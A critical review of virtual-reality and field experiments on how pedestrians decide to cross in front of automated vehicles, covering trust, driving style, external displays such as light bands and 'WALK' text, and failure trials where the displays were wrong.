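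In half the trials where the car yielded, a cyan light band pulsed around the windscreen as the car crept forward. Nobody had explained the light to the participants. It reduced the average time from 7.8 to 7.2 seconds, but only where there was no zebra crossing, and the crossing itself made a much larger difference. When 31 of the participants were asked in interviews what they had used to decide, 18 named the car's speed and six named the light. Ten took the light as a signal to go, nine thought it meant the car was yielding, and ten were completely unsure what it meant.

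When the car yielded, the direction it came from made no difference to crossing times, although 23 of the 31 participants said it had affected their decisions. Twelve found it easier to cross when the car came from the road opposite, and seven when it came from the right.

### Driving style, trust and perceived risk

Jayaraman and colleagues tested whether a car's driving style affects trust. Their 30 participants, nearly all students, wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried numbered balls across a two-lane, one-way street, a task meant to draw their attention away from the crossing. This took six crossings in each condition. Every participant experienced all three driving styles, with and without a traffic signal. The cars approached at 35 mph (15.6 m/s).

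| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car starts to react | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Response to someone waiting to cross | slows to 4 m/s | slows to 7 m/s | keeps its speed |
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Braking needed to stop from full speed (calculated) | 2.6 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 13.5 m/s² |

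Jayaraman and colleagues report that the cars always stopped for someone on the road. To stop from full speed, the aggressive car would have had to brake far harder than its listed maximum, and harder than an ordinary road car can. Participants may therefore have been reacting in part to driving they would never meet on a street.

Participants who saw the driving as more aggressive trusted the cars less. A traffic signal raised trust and weakened that link, perhaps because people expected an AV to obey a red light however it drove. But the analysis used participants' ratings of aggressiveness instead of each car's actual driving style. Ratings rose as the driving style became more aggressive, from 2.7 to 3.4 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. However, a person who distrusts AVs may also rate the same driving as more aggressive, so the analysis does not isolate the effect of the driving on trust.

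When trust was higher, pedestrians crossed closer to the cars, spent more time jaywalking and, unexpectedly, waited longer. Trust was unrelated to walking speed. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the cars felt less hurried. A simpler explanation is the traffic signal, which could produce all three links even if trust had no effect on behaviour. The researchers related behaviour to the average trust in each condition, and trust was higher where there was a signal. There, people waited for the light, the cars then stopped close to the crossing, and anyone who did not wait could be jaywalking against a red light.

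The gaze results have a similar problem. People who trusted the cars more looked at them less while crossing, with correlations of −0.34 for normal driving and −0.25 for aggressive driving. These figures may also reflect the signal, because each person met each driving style once with a signal and once without. Participants looked at the defensive cars most, for 25% of the time compared with 13% for the aggressive ones, possibly because slow cars stay in view longer.

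Jayaraman and colleagues propose that an automated vehicle could estimate pedestrians' trust from their gaze and waiting time, then drive more aggressively when they trust it too much. Gaze and waiting time are too weakly linked to trust to support this, and the vehicle should be least aggressive toward people who are not looking at it.

*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) studied trust in a much larger sample of 603 people, who watched a virtual-reality video in an online survey. In the video, nine automated trucks drove past in a platoon, a convoy in which each truck automatically follows the one ahead. The trucks kept a steady 20 km/h while the gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 seconds. Participants pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross. The average gap they accepted was 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted gaps of 3 seconds or less.

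Trust had no direct link to the gap people accepted. Those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and those who saw less risk accepted shorter gaps. An indirect link through perceived risk seems plausible, but participants rated the risk after they had chosen a gap, so the choice may have influenced the rating. The gaps also always came in the same order, so anyone who held out for a longer one had also waited longer. This makes it hard to tell whether people accepted a gap because they judged it safe or because they were impatient.

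At 20 km/h, a truck covers about 30 metres in the average time of 5.35 seconds. Trucks in a platoon drive roughly 10 metres apart to save fuel. At 20 km/h, a 10-metre gap passes in 1.8 seconds, so most people in this study would have had to wait for the whole platoon to go by.

### Do pedestrians exploit vehicles that always stop?

If a car always stops for anyone in its path, a pedestrian who knows this could walk out whenever they like. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) illustrates this with a calculation. Crossing in front of a car that yields is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth −1, and a crash is worth −1,000. If the car yields with probability *p*, crossing is worth *p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is better than waiting only if *p* is above 99.8%. With these numbers, a pedestrian is better off waiting for a driver who yields 99 times out of 100,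 but better off walking out in front of a car that is certain to stop. The values are invented, but they show why a car that is almost certain to yield could change pedestrians' behaviour even if drivers who usually yield do not.

The claim that pedestrians exploit AVs means that they step out in front of AVs that would otherwise have gone first, because they expect the AVs to stop. Crossing after an AV has already yielded does not count. To test the claim, researchers need a human-driven car that moves in the same way for comparison, some AVs that do not yield, so that stepping out carries a risk, and enough sessions for people to learn how the cars behave. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) describes a headset experiment that meets some of these requirements, with some AVs that negotiated in real time and others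 that did not yield.

Şahin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between crossing in front of AVs and human-driven cars. In their headset game, 36 people delivered pizzas across a street for points and a payment they believed depended on their performance. A gap of about 3 seconds opened in the traffic, and the next vehicle was either an AV or a human-driven car. Participants could signal to a human driver, who stopped half the time. The estimated probability of crossing was 73% in front of an AV and 26% in front of a human-driven car. When the researchers kept only the trials in which they considered the risk equal, including those where the driver had agreed to stop, the probabilities were 71% for AVs and 72% for human-driven cars.

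This suggests that people respond to how likely the vehicle is to stop, and that automation matters little beyond that. But the researchers had told participants that AVs would always yield, and every AV did. The experiment therefore shows how people act once they believe this, but not whether they would come to believe it. The second comparison also excludes some trials based on what the participant and the driver did, so the two groups of trials are no longer random samples.

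Social rules also affected whether pedestrians crossed. The probability of crossing fell from 38% to 16% when a virtual police officer was present, even though the officer stepped in only half the time. This is evidence against the prediction that pedestrians will take over the streets, unless fines and disapproval stop deterring them.

Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) ran a headset study with 18 people. In part of the study, participants faced a constant stream of AVs that would not yield. According to Şahin and colleagues, participants let a few cars pass and then crossed to save time, counting on the emergency brakes. There were no human-driven cars for comparison, so people might have lost patience with those as well.

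In contrast, the largest of these headset experiments found that people waited longer to cross when there were AVs on the road. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2020) tested about 180 people at four places in the Toronto area. Waits were also longer with wider lanes and denser traffic. However, the analysis covered only safe crossings, so it may leave out the boldest behaviour. Şahin and colleagues note that some teenagers in this experiment noticed the cars reacting to them and began stepping back and forth to play with them.

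People may also start out wary and grow bolder. In the experiment behind *‘I did it because…’*, a paper about participants' own reasons for crossing, 30 people encountered automated cars and lorries in two headset sessions. In the second session, they set off 31% earlier, looked at the vehicle 59% less and had 56% fewer of the small changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. Time pressure had a stronger effect on looking. Participants in a hurry looked at the vehicle 91% less than those who were not, and decided about 47% faster.

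This change might be the start of exploitation, but people getting used to a headset would probably change in the same way. Including human-driven cars in both sessions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, people who look less are less likely to notice a vehicle that is not going to stop.

A yielding AV can also put people at risk from other traffic. Lee, Madigan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a two-lane road in which AVs always stopped and conventional cars never did. When an AV yielded in the near lane, older participants were more likely than younger ones to cross at short gaps, even when a conventional car was approaching in the far lane.

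It is less clear whether the label "automated" changes behaviour by itself. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites three studies with real cars that only appeared to drive themselves. In one, people felt less comfortable crossing in front of the supposed AV. In the other two, they crossed much as they did in front of ordinary cars. Ye and colleagues cite a headset experiment in Delft in which people who recognised the vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross. The label probably matters mainly because it changes what people expect the vehicle to do. Most participants in these experiments had little experience on which to base those expectations, unlike people who now meet robotaxis every day.

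## Displays on the outside of the vehicle: do they change when pedestrians cross?

Gentle braking is hard to see at first, but an external display can show, as soon as the braking starts or earlier, that a car will yield. If pedestrians understand the display and act on it, they should start crossing sooner.

### What the displays show

Each of the main designs has its own difficulty.

| Design | Example | Difficulty |
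|---|---|---|
| Light band | a cyan strip that changes its pattern when the car yields | people have to learn the pattern |
| Text | "WALK" or "Braking" | people need to know the language and be close enough to read it |
| Symbol | a walk or don't-walk sign | it looks like a traffic signal but comes from only one vehicle |
| Face | a smile when the car yields | a sad face could refer to the car or to the pedestrian |
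| Projection | a zebra crossing on the road in front of the car | people may treat it as a real crossing |
| Sound | a voice that says "I'm stopping, you can cross" | everyone nearby hears it |

Many light bands are cyan because that colour has no settled meaning in traffic, but their patterns vary. Wilbrink and Oehl (2026), in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, used a band that glows steadily while the car drives itself and pulses when it yields. *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a headset study from the University of Minho in Portugal, used a band that glows steadily when the car is yielding and flashes when it is not, so a pedestrian who had learned one code would misread the other.

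Displays also differ in whether they describe the vehicle, as "Braking" does, or instruct the pedestrian, as "Walk" does. Researchers call the first kind allocentric and the second egocentric. An instruction is easier to follow because the pedestrian doesn't have to work out what the car's action means for them, but the car cannot confirm that the whole street is safe. For this reason, *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025) argues that a display should show only the vehicle's present state and intended manoeuvre, which it notes is consistent with current discussions about standards at the United Nations and ISO.

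### An early comparison of four displays

An early headset experiment, published in 2019, compared several designs under the same conditions. Its 28 participants, whose average age was 25, stood beside a two-lane road with no marked crossing. Cars approached at 50 km/h, and those that yielded began braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres from the participant. Participants stayed in place and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

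The cars had either no display or one of four: a lamp that worked as a front brake light, a moving bar of light, a smiley, or the word "WALK". The display changed only on yielding cars, at 50 metres (before braking began), 35 metres (as it began) or 20 metres (after it began). Each participant saw about 340 vehicles in half an hour, and one in seven or eight yielded.

Without a display, participants felt safe for 5.5 of the 8.4 seconds in which a yielding car approached and stood still. With a display, this rose to between 6.2 and 6.4 seconds. Much of the increase came at the point where people are usually least willing to cross. When the car was 20 metres away, at most 5 of the 28 participants felt safe if there was no display or if it had only just changed. If the display had changed at 35 or 50 metres, between 11 and 20 did.

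At 20 metres, the car was still travelling at about 34 km/h and would have reached the crossing point in just over two seconds if it had stopped braking. Many of these participants were therefore relying on the display to some extent, and when it changed at 50 metres, some pressed the button before the car had begun to slow. Their reliance was reasonable because the car always yielded after the display changed. The experiment did not test what would happen if the display was wrong.

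When the car did not yield, participants felt safe for 17 to 20% of the approach, with no significant difference between the displays and no display. They felt safe for 20% of the approach with a Smart and 16% with a large Ford pickup, as expected from looming. When the car yielded, its size made almost no difference.

The four displays did about equally well on average, but "WALK" worked from the first encounter, while participants needed practice with the other three. When shown pictures afterwards, 27 of the 28 participants said they would feel safe to cross if they saw "WALK", compared with 22 for the smiley, 18 for the front brake light and 17 for the moving bar. However, the smiley had the best average ranking, and three participants found the text hard to read from far away in the headset.

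### A message that the car will not yield

The displays in that experiment did not change when a car was not going to stop, whereas the Minho researchers tested an explicit warning. Their 41 participants stood at a crosswalk and pressed a button to cross between a conventional car and an AV. The AV followed 2, 3 or 4 seconds behind the car, at 35 to 50 km/h. The researchers explained both light patterns beforehand. In half the trials the band lit up when the AV was 35 metres away, and in the rest it stayed off.

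Participants crossed sooner when the display signalled that the AV was yielding, and crossed less often when it signalled that the AV would not stop. In yielding trials, the effect was greatest while the AV was between 25 and 15 metres away. The AV started braking at 25 metres, so the display helped most early in the braking, when it is hardest to see.

The warning seems to have worked only if it was already lit when people decided whether to cross. With a 3-second gap, an AV at 35 or 40 km/h was 29 or 33 metres away when the first car had passed, so its light was on, and participants crossed less often than in front of an AV without a light. At 45 km/h, the AV was 37.5 metres away, and its light came on a fifth of a second later and made little difference. This pattern appears in the plotted results, but the display's effect did not depend significantly on speed or gap in the statistical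 model.

*Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* reports no increase in perceived safety, but its questionnaires covered AVs in general rather than each crossing, so they are weak evidence on whether this display made people feel safer.

In an earlier CAVE experiment by the same researchers, people tended to cross more often when the display signalled that the vehicle would not stop. The researchers attribute the different result in the new experiment to its greater realism. But they also changed the display's colours, partly to reduce confusion, and had people press a button instead of walking. Any of these changes could explain why the warning worked this time.

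### A second pedestrian at the kerb

Alam and colleagues placed a virtual person 2 to 10 metres from each of their 50 participants. The figure stood still, either between the participant and the approaching car or beyond the participant. The car approached at 50 km/h and sometimes yielded, with or without a light bar that changed from a steady glow to a moving pattern when braking began. Participants squeezed a trigger whenever they felt it was unsafe to cross. Nobody stepped into the road, so the study measured how safe participants felt rather than how they crossed.

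The display reduced participants' average feeling of risk from 34 to 31 on a scale from 0 to 100. It made little difference when the car did not yield, so the reduction in yielding trials must have been about 7 points. The display had a much larger effect on participants' ratings of how well they understood the car's intention, which rose from 57 to 79. These ratings improved for non-yielding cars too, but people did not feel safer crossing in front of them.

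The second pedestrian had little effect on perceived risk. It never moved, yet participants who could see it rated the influence of its "behaviour" at an average of 34 out of 100. People may therefore overstate in questionnaires how much others influence them.

When the car yielded, participants felt slightly safer if the virtual pedestrian was visible, possibly only because the car stopped farther away from them. It always stopped 3 metres before the first person in its path, so when the virtual pedestrian was first, it stopped 5 to 13 metres from the participant. The experiment also didn't establish whether participants thought the signal was meant for them or for the virtual pedestrian. More than half of those who suggested improvements wanted the virtual pedestrian to behave more like a real one, which would make a better test of that question.

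### Displays in more than one lane

A correct signal from one car can endanger a pedestrian who applies it to the whole street. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* tested this with two lanes of AVs travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars had no display, descriptive text ("Braking" or "Driving") or instructions ("Walk" or "Stop"). The researchers paired these in every combination and chose trials in which one lane yielded and the other did not.

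| Where the displays were | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| Neither lane | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 s with instructions, 8.9 s with descriptions |
| Far lane only | 9.1 s with instructions, 9.5 s with descriptions |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s |

Displays in one lane shortened the wait and reduced participants' reported mental effort. Displays in both lanes lengthened the wait and increased the effort. The researchers interpret the longer waits as a sign of mental overload. But with only one lane yielding, a pedestrian could see "Walk" on one car and "Stop" on another, and waiting is a sensible response to that.

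The time between the pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car arriving is a better indication of danger. In the near lane, this averaged 2.6 seconds without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with displays in one lane, and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with displays in both. The researchers count anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. With displays in both lanes, people waited longer but still crossed with less time to spare.

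The study also counted how many people were "misled" when the near cars did not yield but a display in the far lane signalled that it was safe to go. Participants counted as misled if their time looking at the near cars and their waiting time both fell below set thresholds. When only the far lane had displays, "Walk" misled 24 of 45 people and "Braking" misled 5 of 45. Instructions like "Walk" saved the most time when they were on the near cars, but they were also easier to apply to the wrong lane.

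The count does not prove that people misunderstood anything, because people also look for less time when a message is clear and quick to read. The researchers had also told participants to pay attention to information on the vehicles, which may have made the displays more influential than they would be on an ordinary street.

Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a possible remedy in which vehicles share information and show one message for the whole street. Their 32 participants walked across a two-lane road with traffic from both directions. An AV in the near lane always yielded. In the far lane, an AV yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no vehicle did.

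With separate displays, each AV projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped, whatever was happening in the other lane. With linked displays, a single AV projected a crossing for the whole group, red while the far lane was unsafe and green once vehicles in both lanes had stopped. An animated Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected.

Participants set off 12.8 seconds after the near AV began slowing when there were no displays, 10.5 seconds with separate displays and 12.2 seconds with linked displays. Only the difference between no displays and separate displays was statistically significant. Most people set off well after the near AV had stopped, because they still had to deal with the far lane. The separate displays therefore mainly shortened the time between the near AV stopping and people setting off, which a careful pedestrian would use to check the other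 direction.

Both kinds of display made participants feel safer, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Neither reduced collisions. There were 7 without displays, 10 with separate displays and 12 with linked displays, all in the far lane. The differences were not significant, and the simulator accounts for many of the collisions. In interviews, participants attributed 13 of the 29 to misjudging distance or time in virtual reality, and another 10 to assuming the vehicles would stop or slow down. Three happened because the participant misread a separate display, thinking its green crossing covered the whole street.

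The red crossing confused people in a different way. Some refused to cross, while others saw the stripes and walked. One participant said it "resembled a zebra crossing, so I crossed even though the light was red". The half of participants who had read about linked displays in advance were more likely to take red as a reminder to be careful. Tran and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against a red zebra crossing than against linking vehicles together.

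### Lights and augmented reality from several cars

Wilbrink and Oehl studied a shared space, a low-speed area with no marked crossings and few formal rules. Their 40 participants faced two groups of vehicles, one from each side, each led by an AV travelling at 20 km/h. The AVs had no display, a light band, an augmented-reality display or both. For the augmented-reality display, the headset simulated smart glasses that add computer graphics to the wearer's view. The graphics showed the AV's path as a cyan strip on the road, with a white line where it would stop.

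Participants first watched videos that explained the displays. They then completed 16 trials in which one, both or neither of the two AVs yielded. They pressed a button and stepped forward when they were ready to cross.

When both cars yielded, participants set off on average 13.9 seconds into the trial without a display, 12.7 seconds with the light band and 11.5 seconds with augmented reality. Adding the light band to the augmented reality made no further difference. The cars drove 40 metres at 20 km/h and then braked at 1 m/s², so they stopped after about 12.8 seconds. Without a display, participants therefore set off on average about a second after the cars had stopped. With the light band, they set off as the cars stopped, and with augmented reality about a second before, when the cars were still moving at around 5 km/h.

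The displays mostly removed pedestrians' hesitation at the end of the car's stop. They did not lead the average pedestrian to walk out in front of a fast-moving car. However, the researchers excluded two participants who had repeatedly set off before the cars began to yield, and an early signal may have endangered those two the most.

Perceived safety also rose. When both cars yielded, the rating on a seven-point scale was 4.4 without a display, 5.3 with the light band and 6.5 with the combination. When neither car yielded, it was 4.5 without a display and 5.8 with the combination. Participants in these trials had to wait for the cars to pass, so the researchers did not analyse their timing. The higher ratings in these trials may mean that participants felt safer because they knew the cars were not going to stop, or that the displays made the whole scene more reassuring, even where caution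 was needed.

The light band reduced mental effort only when both cars yielded. Augmented reality reduced it whether both cars, one or neither yielded, perhaps partly because it showed exactly where a car would stop, which the light band could not.

### How large the effect is

| Study | Effect on crossing | Effect on feelings | Non-yielding vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-person experiment | not measured by walking | felt safe 0.7 to 0.9 s longer when the car yielded | included; no significant effect |
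| *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* | earlier when yielding, fewer crossings when not | no increase reported | included |
| Alam and colleagues | not measured | lower risk when yielding, better understanding throughout | included |
| *Are eHMIs always helpful?* | 2.2 to 4.0 s sooner with displays in one lane, 1.7 to 3.4 s later with both | less mental effort with one lane, more with both | included |
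| Tran and colleagues | 2.3 s sooner with separate displays, no clear effect with linked ones | felt safer with both | far lane only |
| Wilbrink and Oehl | 1.2 s sooner with a light band, 2.5 s with augmented reality | felt safer with all displays | included, but timing not analysed |

There appears to be no pooled estimate of how much displays change crossing times, and averaging the figures in the table would not produce a useful one. Wilbrink and Oehl measured time from the beginning of the trial, Tran and colleagues from when the near car began to slow, and the Minho researchers from when the first vehicle had passed. Participants walked in some studies and pressed a button in others. The cars' speeds, the number of lanes and what participants knew about the displays also varied.

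When every car that matters is yielding, pedestrians consistently set off or feel safe sooner if they can see a signal they understand. The gain is usually a second or two, but it was smaller in Madigan and colleagues' CAVE experiment, where nobody had explained the light.

### Do automated vehicles need displays?

Supporters of displays first cite slow, unclear encounters as a reason to use them. Wilbrink and Oehl argue that people in shared spaces have few rules to rely on and that AVs brake more smoothly and less expressively than human drivers. Tran and colleagues note that pedestrians tend to look for a signal from the driver when traffic is slow and the vehicle's movement is ambiguous, which fits the more frequent gestures in the Leeds car park.

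Sceptics reply that designers can make the car's movement clearer. A car can stop well short of the pedestrian to show that it is waiting, or creep forward to show that it is about to go. A display can also save less time at low speed. A car travelling at 10 km/h and braking at a gentle 1 m/s² stops in less than three seconds, and the pedestrian can then see that it has stopped.

A stationary car gives no movement cues about what it will do next. Without displays, 18 of Tran and colleagues' 32 participants said they felt unsafe because they did not know whether the car had detected them or might drive off again. A driver's wave would settle this, and so would a display that stayed on for as long as the car was going to wait. Uncertainty about stopped cars is a better argument for displays than the claim that people cannot see a car slowing down.

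The second argument for displays is that if pedestrians cross earlier, the car may not need to stop completely, which keeps traffic moving. The evidence for earlier crossing is good, but sceptics can object that the conditions were favourable. Researchers usually explained the displays in advance, and the displays were always right. When Madigan and colleagues tested a light without explaining it, some people had no idea what it meant. Supporters can answer that people learn quickly. In the 28-person experiment, the other displays came close to the level of "WALK" after nine encounters. But those participants saw one design at a time, and a real street could have several manufacturers' designs at once.

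Supporters also cite greater trust and perceived safety, which would be a drawback if they made people bolder in front of cars that were not going to stop. The experiments found no sign of this when the displays were correct and people had only one AV to judge. People in the 28-person and 50-person studies felt no safer in front of non-yielding cars with displays, and the Minho participants crossed less often. Problems arose when there was a second lane and people relied on one car's signal to judge other traffic too. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which some participants who saw a positive signal then failed to notice distracted drivers in the next lane.

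The case against displays starts from the claim that pedestrians can rely on the vehicle's movement alone. When the Minho researchers asked what mattered most in deciding to cross, participants mentioned speed 19 times and the display five times. In a 2017 field experiment by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 76% of 50 participants noticed the display, but only 12% said it influenced their decision. Displays had no significant effect on how long participants took to decide.

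However, people's accounts of their decisions are not a reliable guide. The display changed how the Minho participants crossed, even though few of them named it. A display can also help when braking is already gentle. Wilbrink and Oehl's light band saved more than a second with cars that slowed at only 1 m/s². None of the six experiments in the table compared a display with the same car braking earlier. They show that displays help for a given way of braking, but a carmaker might get much of the same benefit by changing its braking software.

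Another objection is that multiple displays create clutter. The multi-lane study supports this, since people waited longer when all the cars had displays than when none did. Yet Wilbrink and Oehl's participants also faced two AVs with displays, and they set off sooner. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wilbrink and Oehl measured timing only when both cars yielded, so the signals agreed, and only the first car in each group had a display. In the multi-lane study, a stream of AVs displayed text, and the messages in the two lanes conflicted. The number of displays may therefore matter less than whether they agree.

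Tran and colleagues propose linking vehicles' displays, which could stop them from contradicting each other, but this would require vehicles from different makers to share data and would not cover cars that cannot communicate. Their system was also cautious by default, keeping the crossing red when no vehicle in the far lane yielded, even though some gaps were long enough to use.

The hardest objection to answer is that a light on a car is visible to everyone. A pedestrian may act on it when the car is stopping for someone else, as in de Winter and Dodou's example. Supporters reply that a display should describe what the car is doing and not invite anyone to cross, since "braking" is true for everyone who sees it. This only partly solves the problem, because a pedestrian also needs to know where the car will stop and for how long.

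Augmented reality can show where the car will stop and give each person only the information relevant to them. It did better than the light band in Wilbrink and Oehl's experiment, but it requires smart glasses, which few pedestrians have. Wilbrink and Oehl therefore recommend keeping a light band for everyone else, though these people would still have to work out whether the car was stopping for them.

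## When the display is wrong or ambiguous

If a car's display lights up every time the car brakes for a pedestrian, researchers cannot tell whether a pedestrian who crosses is responding to the light or the braking. Trials without a display show that people can judge a car by its movement, but not that they still do so when a light gives them a quicker cue. Trials in which the display always matches the braking therefore cannot reveal over-reliance on the display. They may even make over-reliance look like a benefit, because a pedestrian who has stopped checking the car's movement sets off sooner.

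In a failure trial, the two cues conflict. The trial works only if participants don't expect it, so each person can provide at most one or two useful failure trials, usually after a long run of correct ones.

### A light on a car that does not stop

In the CAVE experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, the two failure trials were trials 37 and 50. By trial 37, each participant had seen the light come on 18 times since the practice session, always correctly. The researchers expected more people to step out in the group whose light normally came on a second before braking than in the group whose light came on a second after, because people who respond immediately to an early light step out before they can check whether the car is braking.

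In the failure trials, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, and the car drove past at 48 km/h. It reached the participant 2.8 seconds later, slightly less time than it takes to walk across the lane, so even someone who set off immediately would not have crossed in time. Almost everyone was already standing at the kerb when the light came on. Some stepped out as soon as they saw it, and a few of these noticed that the car was not slowing and stepped back.

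Of the 53 participants in the main analysis, 19 (36%, although the abstract gives 35%) were on the road when the car passed, some far enough out to be hit. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with its light off, the same 53 people were on the road only four times in 636 encounters. The researchers had excluded seven people who often walked out in front of the car, which makes the difference look slightly larger but cannot explain its size.

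| | Early-light group (28 people) | Late-light group (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On the road at the first failure | 10 | 9 |
| On the road at the second failure | 0 | 5 |
| Distance of the car when the light normally came on (calculated) | 46 or 56 m | 21 or 31 m |
| Distance of the car when the light came on in failure trials | 38 m | 38 m |

The second failure produced the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait a moment and check the car, whereas a late light left too little time for that. Both groups entered the road later after the first failure than before it. But the failure trials also changed the timing of the light, which came on with the car closer than the early-light group had ever seen it and farther away than the late-light group had. The late-light group may have thought they had more room than usual. The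 difference between the groups came from only five people, too few to tell which explanation is right.

In the failure trials, trust fell to between 1.6 and 2.4 on the ten-point scale and perceived risk rose to between 7.8 and 8.9. Both recovered almost at once, although the early-light group trusted the car somewhat less afterwards than before. The ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, because the two groups reported similar trust at the second failure but only one group had people in the road.

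The 36% figure partly reflects participants' trust in the researchers, who had explained the light without warning that it could be wrong. Other features of the experiment also encouraged participants to rely on the light. The researchers had made it brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. There was no other traffic to watch, and the car came round a blind bend, which left little time to judge its speed.

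The experiment therefore shows that people can learn within an hour to follow a display without checking the car, but it doesn't show how often they would do so on a street. The instruction is plausible, though, because a carmaker that fitted such a light would presumably tell the public what it meant.

### A car that brakes for something else

The car in those failure trials never slowed, so a participant who watched it closely could have spotted the fault. A mistake is harder to avoid when the car is braking for a reason other than yielding to the participant.

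Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, used virtual reality headsets to place 30 people beside a one-lane road. To the left, two cars were waiting at a red light. Two more approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between these two cars. The first drove past to join the queue. As it passed, the second began braking to stop either 3 metres short of the participant or farther on, behind the queue.

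The two manoeuvres look almost identical at first. The yielding car braked at 2.4 m/s² and the queueing car at 1.5 m/s², so after one second their positions differed by less than half a metre. The queueing car reached the crossing point 3.8 seconds after the gap opened, still travelling at about 27 km/h. Someone who set off immediately at an ordinary walking pace would be across 0.8 seconds before it arrived, but someone who waited until it was less than 30 metres away would still be on the road.

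Each participant completed 30 trials with no display, 30 with a slowly pulsing cyan light band and 30 with flashing headlights. In each set the car yielded 24 times and queued six times. (The paper reverses these numbers elsewhere, but the listed order of trials supports this version.) The display came on whenever the car began to brake, whether to yield or to queue, and the researchers did not explain it to participants. Drivers in Britain commonly flash their headlights to let somebody go, even though the Highway Code does not allow it, so participants already had a meaning in mind for the headlights but not for the light band.

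When the car was queueing, participants crossed in 54 to 57% of trials, with little difference between the displays. Most of them started crossing as soon as the gap opened, which was safe. The displays mattered between the two peaks, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and its intention was unclear.

| Share of trials in which people set off between the peaks | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
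|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The headlights raised the share by more than half whether or not the car was going to yield. They encouraged people to cross but did not help them tell when it was safe. The light band made no significant difference.

People were still about twice as likely to set off in this range when the car was yielding, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that pedestrians could read its braking. Some of this difference arises because people had more time to set off, as the yielding car spent about four seconds in the range and the queueing car about three, but the extra second alone would not double the share who did.

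The queueing car hit participants 11 times in 174 trials with flashing headlights, compared with 3 times in 348 trials for the other two conditions combined. But only five people had any collisions, so these totals depend heavily on a few individuals. The researchers had also excluded one person whom the car hit in 17 of 18 trials.

Participants became more careful with practice. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions occurred in the first or second queueing trial of a set. When the car yielded, people with a display tended to set off later as the trials went on, apparently waiting for the braking to become clear. When the car queued, they increasingly left at once or stayed where they were. Lee and colleagues compare this with earlier research on drivers in Malaysia, who often encounter unreliable turn indicators and pay more attention to how other vehicles move than British drivers do.

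The two experiments suggest that people over-rely on a signal when they think they know what it means. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had told their participants what the signal meant, while Lee and colleagues' participants knew their signal from ordinary driving. The unexplained light band misled few people, if any, but it also did not help them cross earlier.

### Do pedestrians follow the display or the car?

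Other experiments in which the display contradicted the car have produced mixed results. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) gave 18 participants a headset in which they saw a car that showed a green walking figure when it was going to stop and a yellow hand when it was not. Both symbols were explained to them. Nine participants experienced one malfunction, in the ninth of 12 trials, and none of the nine stepped out.

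This seems to contradict the CAVE experiment, but the malfunction there came in two versions that alternated between participants. Only four or five people saw the dangerous one, a green figure on a car that kept going. Even if 36% of people would step out, there would be an 11 to 17% chance that none of four or five would. The rest saw a yellow hand on a car that came to a complete stop. They made the harmless mistake of following the display instead of the car, and told the experimenter that they had waited because of the hand.

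A much larger online experiment found that a false signal made people more willing to cross. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, 149 people watched videos of a small car or a bus that either slowed down or kept to 30 km/h. In some videos, a light band began to pulse when the vehicle was 25 metres away, which participants knew was a signal that it would yield. Each video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, and people rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7.

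| Average willingness to cross | No display | Pulsing light band |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, slowing | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Small car, not slowing | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Bus, slowing | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Bus, not slowing | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The light added 1.7 to 1.9 points in every row. People seem to have added the two cues together instead of using one to check the other. A car with a false signal scored almost as high as one that was slowing without a display.

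These ratings probably exaggerate the danger. At 30 km/h, a vehicle 11 metres away arrives in 1.3 seconds, and few people would start crossing a real road in front of it. Speed is also hard to judge in a short video. The researchers excluded 29 people who had not noticed the changes in speed or were unsure about them. They also cite an experiment by Dey and colleagues with a real car, in which people relied mainly on the car's movement when the display contradicted it.

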